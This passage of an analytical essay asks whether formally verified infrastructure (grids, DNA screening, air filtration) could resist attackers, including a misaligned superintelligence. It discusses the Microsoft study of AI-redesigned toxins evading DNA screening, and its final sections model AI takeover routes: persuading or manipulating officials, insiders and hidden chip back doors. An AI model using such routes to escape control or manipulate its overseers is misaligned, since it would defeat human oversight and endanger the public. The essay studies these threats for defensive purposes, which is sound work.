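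Researchers have proved that learned controllers can keep models of modest grids stable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2023), Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang avoided checking states one by one by restricting what the neural network could learn. Each controller has to push back harder the further the frequency strays, and they used a Lyapunov function to prove that any such controllers keep the modelled grid stable. They tested the method on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The proof assumes that lines have no losses and voltages are constant, a common simplification that isn't true of a real grid.

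In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2021), Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis studied a larger grid but an easier task. Their networks classify grid states as secure or insecure and don't control anything. The researchers computed ranges of inputs over which a network is certain to give the same answer, and also found cases where a tiny change in the input changes the answer. Their largest grid had 162 buses. National transmission grids can have thousands, so neither result comes close to a guarantee for a real grid.

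One way to verify larger grids is to write a separate proof for each region. Each proof assumes that the power crossing the region's borders stays within agreed limits, and shows that the region itself keeps to those limits. ARIA's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions in this way, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead ARIA theory projects. The regions would still depend on one another, because a 10% shortfall in one could make it breach the agreed limits, and its neighbours' proofs would then no longer apply.

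ARIA has funded a good deal of this theory. Its call for physical applications gave energy networks as an example, but it later refocused that part of the programme to include purely cybersecurity projects. The May 2026 thesis still lists grid balancing among applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but neither the thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports findings from a grid project. The case for verified grid control therefore still rests mainly on academic work with test models.

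### Leaving the clever part unproven

Engineers can also pair the neural network with a monitor and a simple backup controller, as davidad proposed, so that they don't have to prove anything about the network by itself. ARIA's 2026 thesis keeps this arrangement, and the proof covers how all three behave together.

Suppose the batteries can supply 3% of the grid's power, and a neural network sells some of it to earn money. The battery proof assumes that 2% is free at all times, so the monitor checks how much would be left before each sale. A sale of 1.5% would leave only 1.5%, so the monitor blocks it, and a simple backup rule keeps 2% in reserve. The network can be any size and hard to interpret, because the safety proof only has to cover the monitor and the backup rule.

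The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives a good reason for leaving the network out, though he wasn't recommending this arrangement. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says even a small AI model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools. Researchers sometimes simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks this makes their conclusions irrelevant. Numerical bugs are common in real models, and a proof about exact numbers would miss them.

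The automatic switches that cut off a million British customers were a crude backup of this kind. They responded to the falling frequency whatever its cause, and they worked when the reserve was too small. A backup like this is worth having because it can save most of the grid when the main plan fails. But it still relies on its measurements. If an attacker can falsify the readings so that empty batteries appear full, the monitor will approve a sale that leaves the grid with no reserve.

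### What proof would have done in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had sent office staff infected documents and then stolen passwords from the companies' networks. On the day, they used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations.

A proof that the grid was stable would not have prevented any of this. The attackers didn't push the grid into an unstable state. They disconnected people from it, and a Lyapunov function for frequency has nothing to do with whether a particular town has power. Proofs about software and access would have done better, but only with the right specifications:

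| What the attackers did | What a proof could have done |
|---|---|
| Sent staff documents containing malicious software | Kept it inside one compartment of the computer, but not stopped anyone from opening the document |
| Logged in to the control networks with stolen passwords | Nothing, unless the specification required more than a password |
| Opened the breakers from the operators' screens | Blocked most of the commands, if the specification limited how many customers one login could cut off |
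| Replaced the software in devices linking the substations to the control rooms | Blocked it, if the devices had to reject software without a valid signature |
| Flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout | Nothing |

The limit on disconnections shows how much work goes into a specification, because someone has to anticipate both attacks and emergencies before the proof starts. Suppose no login may cut off more than 5,000 customers in ten minutes without a second person's approval. Cutting off 225,000 from one login would then take about seven and a half hours, giving operators time to notice. But in 2019 the British grid had to cut off a million customers within moments. A sensible rule would apply to commands from a control room and exempt automatic switches that respond to their own frequency measurements.

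The Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by sending people to close the breakers by hand. Unlike software, physical systems can be restored this way as long as their owners keep the manual switches and enough people who know how to use them. Manual switches would help much less against an attacker who damaged large transformers, since replacements can take months or years to arrive.

Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send their signals over dedicated wires, and ARIA is concerned that many now send them over the internet. The verified firewall that davidad proposed in 2025 would secure connections between two fixed points, and a proof would rule out bugs that let attackers in through the firewall itself. It might have made no difference in Ukraine, because the attackers had real passwords and even a perfectly correct firewall admits anyone who meets its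 rules. Stolen passwords alone would not be enough if the rules also required a physical key at each end.

The firewall was a proposal that ARIA had not built. It was a sensible place to start, because most of the proof would be about software and the world model could be small. ARIA's 2026 thesis leaves controllers for energy systems until later, when the tools have matured.

Even a firewall depends on the physics of the hardware it runs on. Omohundro points to Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program never writes to those neighbouring rows, so a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would not rule out the attack. He thinks a full solution would need a model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. Chipmakers have used formal methods for decades, but mainly to show that the digital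 design is correct.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs of this kind will not protect people from the most important AI threats, at least in the near term. His simplest argument is that no such proofs exist, even though a proof that a drone can't crash would have been worth a lot of money long before anyone worried about AI. He thinks we would already have several examples if such proofs were at all practical.

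Dickson discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that no transistor in the computer would fail. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

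A spacecraft is close to the worst case because its engineers can't test it on Mars beforehand, whereas grid engineers can continually measure their system and compare it with the model. A remote attacker also has to get in through software or people, so proofs could prevent a larger share of remote attacks on a grid than of spacecraft accidents on Mars. Dickson's second example, self-driving cars, is harder to answer. Companies have spent heavily on these cars, with lives at stake and plenty of data, but the proofs they use still cover only the car's simplified model of the road.

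He also says that advocates expect failure rates of 0%, while real engineering only produces estimates. This is unfair to davidad, whose example specification allows a one in 10,000 chance of harm. But a proof of a probability depends on the model just as much as a proof of certainty. A model of the British grid that left out the relays on small generators would have underestimated the risk of a blackout, even if the proof was correct.

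Even a perfect model needs data on the starting state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that took several years to map about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Grids are far easier to measure than brains, but operators still don't know the condition of every line and relay, and the relays mattered in 2019.

Dickson's best objection for grids is that a proof may not describe the machine actually in use. Even if a checker confirms the proof, people still have to know that their machine matches the one it describes, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. He concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspection, which a company with thousands of unattended substations can't easily provide. ARIA now also treats matching the proof to the machine as an open problem, and says that people relying on a proof need good reason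 to believe it is about the system they actually have.

Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. Experts have already spent millions of hours on modelling, and he expects human-level AI to be one more kind of expert, so he thinks only a superintelligence would make a big difference. This seems too pessimistic about the desk work, since a thousand times as many experts could, in principle, do thirty years of it in eleven days. But they still couldn't make a transformer age faster to see how it fails, or read a relay's setting without somebody visiting it.

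Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. In his view, engineers have used little formal verification because it was laborious and their enemies were weak, and both are about to change. He also said that people don't need to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with the proof in mind. The batteries are a small example, since an engineer who makes them respond at a steady rate gets a one-line certificate. The reply works less well for the rest of the grid, which was built without such proofs in mind.

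He rejected Dickson's claim that physics lacks a complete set of rules. He argued that physicists have equations that appear to cover everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models based on them, which researchers have begun to translate into proof languages such as Lean. Another commenter replied that nobody really derives those models from the basic equations. Engineers choose different approximations for each job, adjust them to fit measurements, and overbuild to suppress whatever the approximations miss.

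This argument about fundamental physics matters less for grids than it might seem. The equation for falling frequency was good enough in 2019. Lightning, two nearly simultaneous large failures and relay settings surprised the operator, and better physics would not have revealed those settings. Hatfield-Dodds makes a more useful objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a proof based on a world model leaves the problem unsolved, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

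Making that list for a grid would probably have identified the Ukrainian breakers and the British relays as dangers sooner than any proof. Once engineers have listed the dangers, though, a proof can show that the controller handles every combination of them within the stated limits, which is more than the engineers could check by hand. Dickson expects verified code to be important in power plants and water treatment, but he objects to treating it as a guarantee about the plant.

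### The lock that nobody has built

Goldhaber's bet with Hatfield-Dodds, $1,000 against $10,000, applies this dispute to an unpickable metal lock. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach".

They agreed on several conditions to make the lock a fair test. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys and be proven impossible to pick. Anyone trying to pick the lock may study the design beforehand, so the lock can't rely on secrecy. The terms call for three copies partly because an attacker might bend something a few hours into a public contest. If nobody makes a credible attempt to pick the lock, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced such a lock, both men give half their stakes to charity. Raymond Arnold of LessWrong, who posts as Raemon, agreed to settle disputes and said he would probably go by a majority vote of the team that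 runs the site.

At these stakes, the bet is worthwhile for Goldhaber only if his chance of winning is above about 9%. So when he lowered his estimate to below 10%, he was close to saying he would no longer take it. He was unsure how far AI alone could speed up the work, so he didn't concede.

Omohundro notes that a burglar with no skill can open many front-door locks by inserting a specially filed key and tapping it with a mallet. A lock is much simpler than a substation, so the designers of a better one would have to model only a few moving parts and whatever an attacker might push into the keyhole.

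If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, we will learn little about whether such a lock is possible. He predicted from the start that the project "won't be attempted" or would fail somewhere between design and picking. Goldhaber has separately defended guaranteed safe AI against the charge that it is vaporware, arguing that several researchers planned to work on concepts first and wait for AI to make building easier. That was a reasonable defence when the paper that set out the approach was less than a year old. But the paper will be more than two and a half years old by the bet's first deadline, at the end of 2026, and AI has already become much better at writing proofs.

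## Biosecurity

Nobody has yet produced a metal lock that is proven secure, even though a lock has only a few moving parts. A living cell would be much harder to verify because it contains billions of molecules, and biologists are still working out what many of them do. Biology matters to this dispute because Yudkowsky's usual example of an AI takeover relies on companies that make DNA to order. In MIRI's edition of his list, an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds deadlier machines. Such companies already exist, although nobody has shown that the last step is possible.

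If DNA synthesis firms refused every dangerous order, the AI in Yudkowsky's story would fail. Yudkowsky answers that the story is only a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this, and presumably something better that he hasn't thought of. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2.

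That's a reasonable reply, since blocking one route doesn't stop an attacker who has others. But it also means that blocking a single route, however well, could never count against his claim. Today's screening probably wouldn't block this route anyway, because it checks for known toxins and parts of known pathogens, and the proteins in the story need not resemble either. It makes more sense to judge screening against lesser dangers, such as the terrorists in the Center for AI Safety's scenario, or an AI that can use existing biology but can't invent a new kind.

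### Checking an order without reading it

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how DNA makers compare each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

An international group of biologists and cryptographers designed SecureDNA, a free system that makes the comparison automatically. They liken it to the software that stops printers from copying banknotes, but their task is harder. New viruses keep appearing, so they have to keep updating the database. The database would be useful to an attacker, so they can't give every DNA maker a copy. And customers want to keep their orders private, because a sequence may be a trade secret.

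SecureDNA divides the work to maintain secrecy. The DNA maker's computer disguises the order and sends it to several independent key holders, who each apply part of a secret key and return the result. The maker then removes the disguise, leaving a set of fingerprints, and sends these to the database. The database also holds only fingerprints, so it can find a match without containing a readable list of hazards.

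| Who | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA maker | Whether the order matches a hazard | The rest of the list |
| Key holders | That somebody is checking an order | What the order is, or whether it matched |
| Database operator | Which fingerprints match | The sequences behind the other fingerprints |

These are statements about messages and keys, so researchers can test them with formal methods. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports the first such analysis of SecureDNA's two main protocols. The researchers described the protocols mathematically and used a program to work out what an attacker could achieve by interfering with the messages. They found a structural flaw that weakened one of the system's protections. People are bad at finding such flaws by reading. The paper gives the example of a login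 protocol from 1978 with a flaw that nobody noticed until 1995, when the computer scientist Gavin Lowe found it with an analysis tool.

The analysis of SecureDNA is good evidence for using formal methods in biosecurity, because it found something that the eminent cryptographers who designed the system had missed. But SecureDNA is for honest DNA makers who want to screen their orders. A proof about its messages can't make anyone else use it or show that its database contains the right hazards.

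### What counts as dangerous

In Tegmark and Omohundro's hardened world, a DNA synthesiser doesn't run without a proof of safety, so somebody has to decide what that proof must establish. It could establish that an order matches nothing on a list of hazards, which is easy to check but lets through any hazard the list leaves out. Allowing only orders on a list of approved sequences would be just as easy to check and much safer, but it would stop most research, because biologists often order DNA to find out what a new sequence does.

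People want a proof that the sequence can't do serious harm, but nobody knows how to state that property completely. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, call function "a broad and ill-defined concept". They say screening is supposed to rule out danger with high confidence, but in practice it rules out only known hazards and their close relatives. It also flags harmless sequences that come from regulated organisms. Experts haven't yet agreed on which biological functions should make the software flag an order.

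Official databases of regulated agents are less exact than they sound because, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, governments don't organise them by sequence. In 2025 an industry group set up a consortium of experts to compile a list of sequences that screening should catch.

No list could contain every functional protein sequence. Each position in a protein can hold any of 20 standard building blocks, so a short protein with 75 positions has 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible sequences. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 10¹¹ sequences may be able to perform even a simple binding task. If the fraction were exactly one in 10¹¹, about 4 × 10⁸⁶ sequences could do this, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

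Abel and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. A working protein has to fold into a suitable shape and meet strict chemical requirements, and AI models can learn to recognise the resulting patterns. They suggest replacing the question "what does this protein do?" with a series of narrower questions, each about whether software can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. If it can't, a human expert reviews the order. They would start with toxins, which scientists understand comparatively well, then move on to the proteins viruses use to enter cells, and leave functions that depend more on the rest of the organism until later.

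Using a model trained on examples to estimate whether a protein is dangerous seems the right way to improve screening, but it gives up on proving the answer. Engineers could prove that a screening machine runs the model correctly and never prints an order that the model rejects, but the model could still be wrong about the protein.

### Kevin Esvelt's laboratory

In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds asked anyone who thinks a world model and a safety specification can guarantee safety to consider what the two could look like for a biology lab. He told readers to "block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research". Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to create SecureDNA and has also worked on powerful techniques that a cautious specification might well forbid.

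If the specification says that no virus in the laboratory may acquire a new ability, it rules out a method Esvelt helped to invent, which uses viruses that infect bacteria to evolve useful proteins quickly. A rule that nothing made in the laboratory may spread in the wild would forbid gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, for example to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. A rule against handling dangerous sequences would stop vaccine research and make it hard to compile SecureDNA's database.

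Davidad's example formula does not name particular techniques, because it limits only the harm that doing nothing would have avoided. But it counts everyone a new vaccine harms without subtracting the people it saves. It would also need a world model that predicts what an altered organism does inside a human body, how an infection spreads, and how other people use the laboratory's published results. Predicting how people use the results may be the hardest, since the same paper can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker.

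Engineers could still prove useful things about the building, such as that the control system never opens both doors of an airlock at once, or that it shuts down an experiment if the exhaust fan stops. Hatfield-Dodds objects that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, so these proofs would not show that the laboratory is safe. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly because he thought it was uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification. Goldhaber replied to his comment and took up the bet about the lock, but did not attempt the laboratory problem.

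In the same discussion, Omohundro suggested proving that voting systems and prediction markets work as intended. Wei Dai answered that this was feasible but didn't address dangers such as AI-created bioweapons, so he couldn't see how it was an alternative to pausing AI. Omohundro replied that these modest aims were only for the first stage and that later infrastructure could put firm limits on AI, but he didn't say how anyone would specify a bioweapon.

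### The Microsoft study

The best evidence on how AI affects DNA screening comes from a confidential project that Microsoft researchers began in late 2023. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether openly available AI could redesign harmful proteins to evade screening software. The team included people from DNA makers and the organisations that write the software. They produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and ran them through the screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

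The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the new versions. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most suppliers updated their software, average detection rose to 72%, and the tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the updated tools missed about 3%. That figure presumably covers only the designs most likely to work, since the tools detected an average of only 72% of all designs.

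A design that screening misses is dangerous only if the protein works. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory on harmless stand-in proteins. They found that a design could have the right predicted shape without keeping the original protein's activity. They concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it worked and escaped screening. Testing designs also took a lot of time, skill and money, which would hinder an attacker too.

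*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of four updated screening tools. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many hazards and one flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers judged updated screening effective against the design tools in wide use, but warned that better design tools could make it ineffective and that no replacement that judges what a sequence does is ready for use yet.

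This work has the same strengths and weaknesses as patching software. The team found a weakness before any known attacker used it, spent ten months working with partners on methods and fixes, and kept it quiet until the updates were widely used. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, imagines screening software that updates itself regularly, as Windows does. But each update may stop working when protein design improves, unlike a proof of memory safety.

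James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. The detection rates therefore describe designs made by researchers, and don't show how well screening would work against a determined enemy, let alone an AI that was better at biology than the people who wrote the software.

The study also shows why the openness that ARIA requires of its software teams doesn't suit biosecurity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the details of a failure could help somebody exploit it. The Microsoft team put its sensitive data and code under the control of a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks the identity and purpose of anyone who requests them. Cryptographers can prove that a screening system used a hidden list correctly,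 but outsiders can't judge the quality of a list they can't read.

### Rules, and the supplier who ignores them

American rules on DNA screening apply mostly through federal research funding. A 2024 White House framework calls for DNA makers to screen orders and verify their customers. It recommends that by October 2026 screening software be able to recognise much shorter pieces of DNA than before. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but in July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues were still measuring tools against the 2024 version.

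Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. Microsoft supports a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening compulsory beyond federally funded research. The bill provides for checks on whether DNA makers comply and penalties if they don't. It would also have officials spend 90 days reviewing the government's overlapping biosecurity powers.

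Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties for DNA makers as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that New Zealand has also proposed rules. It objects that all these efforts still focus on comparing orders with known pathogens, so even full compliance would not address unfamiliar hazards.

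Screening only some DNA makers' orders protects much less than the percentage covered suggests. Suppose 95% of makers screen perfectly and 5% don't screen at all. If a careless customer picks a maker at random, there is a 95% chance that somebody will question a dangerous order. But an attacker who knows which makers don't screen will order from one of them, so the screening gives no protection against him. Raising coverage from 50% to 95% barely affects such an attacker, who can avoid screening until the last 5% of makers adopt it too. Ticong reports that some vendors still don't screen orders.

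DNA screening is in a worse position than cybersecurity, where a hospital that installs a verified operating system protects itself even if no other hospital does. A DNA maker that screens its orders pays for the work and may lose customers, while the attacker buys elsewhere. The federal rules have a similar weakness because they mainly bind government-funded researchers, who have a lot to lose by misusing DNA.

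Screening has some value even if not every supplier does it. Many would-be attackers don't know which suppliers screen, and asking might expose them. If only a few suppliers refuse to screen, the police can watch those suppliers more closely. But a national law can't compel foreign suppliers to screen, and a government with its own laboratories doesn't need to buy from anyone. Ticong quotes Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, who worries that attention to software flaws may distract people from secret state weapons programmes.

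An AI would choose its suppliers at least as carefully as a human attacker would. Screening would block the route in Yudkowsky's story only if nearly every supplier in the world took part and the software could detect a hazard that nobody had seen before.

### Protection that needs no list

*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that software filters can't reliably flag known threats and are even less likely to catch new ones. It recommends putting more effort into the response, including rapid laboratory tests and factories that can quickly switch to making a new treatment. Some physical defences need even less information about the threat. A respirator catches particles largely according to their size, so it doesn't matter whether the virus inside one is natural or designed by an AI.

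An N95 mask, the common disposable respirator, filters out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test and costs about a dollar. A reusable rubber half-mask costs a few tens of dollars and lasts much longer. American workplace rules credit either kind, when properly fitted, with cutting the wearer's exposure to a tenth. The benefit to a whole population is smaller, mostly because people don't wear masks all the time. In a large trial published in 2022, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out cloth and surgical masks in Bangladeshi villages and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9%.

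Cleaner indoor air works without anyone remembering to put on a mask. Engineers often estimate the risk of airborne infection with the Wells-Riley equation:

$$P = 1 - e^{-D}$$

*P* is the chance of infection and *D* is the dose a person breathes in, in units that allow for how infectious the germ is. If the air in a room is well mixed and the source is constant, the dose is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces old air. If a worker has a 30% chance of infection in an office with one air change an hour, the dose is about 0.36. Six air changes an hour would cut the dose to about 0.06 and the risk to about 6%. A portable filter that adds several air changes an hour to a small room costs a few hundred dollars.

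In a 2022 study, Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region. Students in rooms with mechanical ventilation were at least 74% less likely to catch COVID-19 than students in rooms without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and only about 3% of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, so other differences between schools may explain part of the effect.

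Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength so short that it hardly penetrates living skin, but it still damages microbes in the air. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) installed five lamps in a room-sized chamber and continuously sprayed in bacteria. The lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour. Each lamp costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars. The lamps also produce some ozone, so the room still needs ventilation. The experiment measured bacteria in a chamber, so it doesn't show how many infections the lamps would prevent among people who also meet in cars, homes and restaurants.

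Broad monitoring can tell people when they need these protections. Laboratories can read fragments of the genetic material in sewage, without deciding in advance what to look for, and search for any sequence that becomes more common week after week. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a sample of a billion fragments will contain about a hundred from it. Reading a billion fragments costs roughly a few thousand dollars. If infections double every three days, people who act three weeks earlier face 1/128 as many infections.

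It is less certain how much warning monitoring gives. In New Haven in 2020, Jordan Peccia and colleagues found that levels of the COVID-19 virus in sewage sludge rose only one to four days before hospital admissions. They were looking for a known virus, which is easier than noticing a new one. Sewage monitoring would have more time to detect a virus that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, and such a virus would also be much more dangerous without that warning.

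Masks, ventilation and far-UVC can together stop an outbreak even if each is imperfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and each measure prevents 35% of the infections that would remain without it, the three together cut that number to 3 × 0.65³, or about 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. These percentages are illustrative, and the measures would do little against a disease that spread through food or insects. But they don't depend on every DNA maker behaving well, and each building that adopts them gets some of the benefit immediately.

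Physical defenses such as respirators and germicidal lamps rely very little on formal proof. Engineers test a respirator by passing particles through it, and a germicidal lamp by counting the bacteria that survive. Verified software could usefully stop an attacker from switching off a building's ventilation or falsifying sewage results. But most of the work is buying equipment, installing it and persuading people to use it. Even if AI designed a vaccine within hours of the first warning, doctors would still want evidence from people who had taken it.

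A plan to protect the world with verified AI therefore has to rely in biology on defences that the AI doesn't verify, such as air filters and lamps. If these work, that is a good reason to buy them, but very weak evidence that proofs can make the world safe. They also don't meet Yudkowsky's conditions for a weak pivotal act, because people can install them now without AI, and cleaner air doesn't stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI.

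## Whether hardened systems could withstand a superintelligence

A verified operating system can keep intruders out of a hospital's computers, and clean air can slow a new virus, but neither helps much if a misaligned superintelligence attacks somewhere else. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's edition of his list, says a sufficiently powerful AI with only a reasonably good channel for influencing the world would easily gain overwhelming abilities that didn't depend on human infrastructure.

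Verified AI could succeed in hardening infrastructure even if no weak pivotal act is enough. An AI that can't break into a verified server might still persuade the person who runs it to cooperate. The underlying disagreement is about how many ways an AI could win, and whether people can block enough of them.

### Alternatives and steps

Suppose an AI has five independent routes to taking over, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%. If engineers harden three of the routes to a 1% chance each, the overall chance of a takeover falls to 38%. But if one of the routes they leave alone has a 90% chance, the same work lowers the overall chance only from 96% to 92%.

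Suppose the AI has only one way to take over, which requires three steps, each with a 90% chance of success. It completes all three 73% of the time. If engineers cut its chance at one of the steps to 10%, it succeeds 8% of the time.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Five alternative routes at 20%; hardening cuts three to 1% | 67% | 38% |
| As above, but one unhardened route stands at 90% | 96% | 92% |
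| Three necessary steps at 90%; hardening cuts one to 10% | 73% | 8% |

Nobody knows the real figures, but the table helps explain why intelligent people disagree so much about hardening. Yudkowsky thinks mostly about alternative routes of attack, so blocking mail-order DNA doesn't impress him. Tegmark and Omohundro treat an attack as a series of steps when they say provably safe infrastructure could stop a terrorist's virus "at every stage", from the chips that run the design software to the drones that spread the virus. But they also repeat a lock-picker's saying that security is only as good as its weakest link, which treats the routes as alternatives.

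Real attacks combine the two. An attacker may need DNA, but could get it by buying from a careless supplier, bribing a technician or stealing a synthesiser. Suppose a way round the hardened step in the table works half the time. The AI's chance of getting past that step then rises from 10% to 55%, and its chance of completing all three steps from 8% to 45%. Hardening is therefore most valuable at a step that every attack requires and no attacker can bypass.

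All these calculations assume that each route or step succeeds or fails independently of the others. This is less plausible for a clever attacker, because its cleverness helps with all of them. The resulting correlation lowers its chance of finding at least one route that works, but raises its chance of completing every step in a series. In the extreme case, where an AI good enough for one is good enough for all, five alternative routes at 20% each would give it only a 20% chance in total, while three required steps at 90% each would give it a 90% chance instead of 73%.

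The attacker can also study all five routes before picking one. If it can try a step with a 10% chance of success ten times without anyone noticing, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The defences may share a weakness too. If three hardened systems rely on the same proof checker, one bug in the checker could let the attacker into all three.

Hardening could help by making an AI's first attack fail in public, so that people can respond before the second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to wait until it is nearly certain of winning, and hardening is much less useful in that case.

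### Persuasion and insiders

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that AIs will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They conclude that no small group should be able to cause a catastrophe, since its members would become targets. They also have little faith in human procedures, noting that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Under their provable contracts, the hardware itself would not act unless certain conditions held.

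One such condition might be that at least five of nine officials agree. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each official, and they decide independently, its chance of persuading five or more is only about 2%, compared with 20% if a single official had sole authority. But if the same argument would persuade either all nine or none, the vote adds no protection. A proof could show that the hardware counts the votes correctly, but not how the officials would respond to an argument nobody has heard yet.

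People also have to be able to change the conditions, or a mistake in them would be permanent. An AI that can't persuade five officials to open the lock might persuade a legislature to rewrite the rule, perhaps for sensible reasons. Moving power from individuals to rules still leaves the rule-makers as targets, though there are more of them and they usually work in public.

Insiders are a problem because the system is supposed to let them in. The standard remedy is to give each person and program only the access their job requires, and Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether hardware could enforce this as a formal specification. Such limits would have reduced the damage one stolen login could do in Ukraine, but they work less well against someone who helps make the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip's design. The capacitor charges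 a little each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, and opens a back door once it is full. The digital design is still correct, so a proof about that design would not reveal the back door. They want protected factories, records of where each chip has been, and chips that people can inspect more easily.

Wei Dai's objection goes further because it involves no break-in. In his example, an AI talks the owner of a fortress out of his own goals. To cover this case, a specification of "secure" would have to distinguish a person who has learned something from one whose goals an AI has subverted. Nobody can write such a specification, because nobody has a precise account of what a person's goals are. Dai doubts that philosophers will produce one in time, and he thinks it would also be hard to get AI to do it.

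Omohundro agreed that the philosophical problems are important but didn't think anyone should try to solve them all now. He argued that if people first secured voting, banking and communications, which are already vulnerable to AI attacks, they would have working institutions through which to settle the deeper questions later.

This is reasonable advice about what to build first, but as an answer to Dai it assumes that people will still have their own goals when they vote, and he worried that they might not. Engineers don't need to solve the philosophy to write cruder rules that are precise enough to enforce. For example, they could bar AIs from sending messages to the people who hold the keys, and make every rule change wait thirty days. Both rules would make persuasion harder, but neither would detect that an AI had changed someone's mind through a newspaper article or a trusted friend.

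### Technology nobody has thought of

A proof of security is always a proof against some class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, Omohundro wants that class to include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. He doesn't think this requires simulating everything the agent might do. A weight on a frictionless spring shows how. Its energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring is a constant *E*, so however long it swings, its distance *x* from the middle satisfies

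$$x \le \sqrt{\frac{2E}{k}}$$

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and 1 joule of energy, the weight never moves more than 10 cm from the middle, and nobody has to work out where it is at any moment.

Omohundro is confident about the underlying physics because the known theories predict every result at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from black holes and other extreme gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. The most powerful collider exceeds 10¹¹ electronvolts but needs 27 km of superconducting magnets, and an AI would find it hard to build one unnoticed. Omohundro allows that a superintelligence may still find flaws in our physics, so he wants systems that people can update and that detect attempts to push them outside the conditions the proofs assume.

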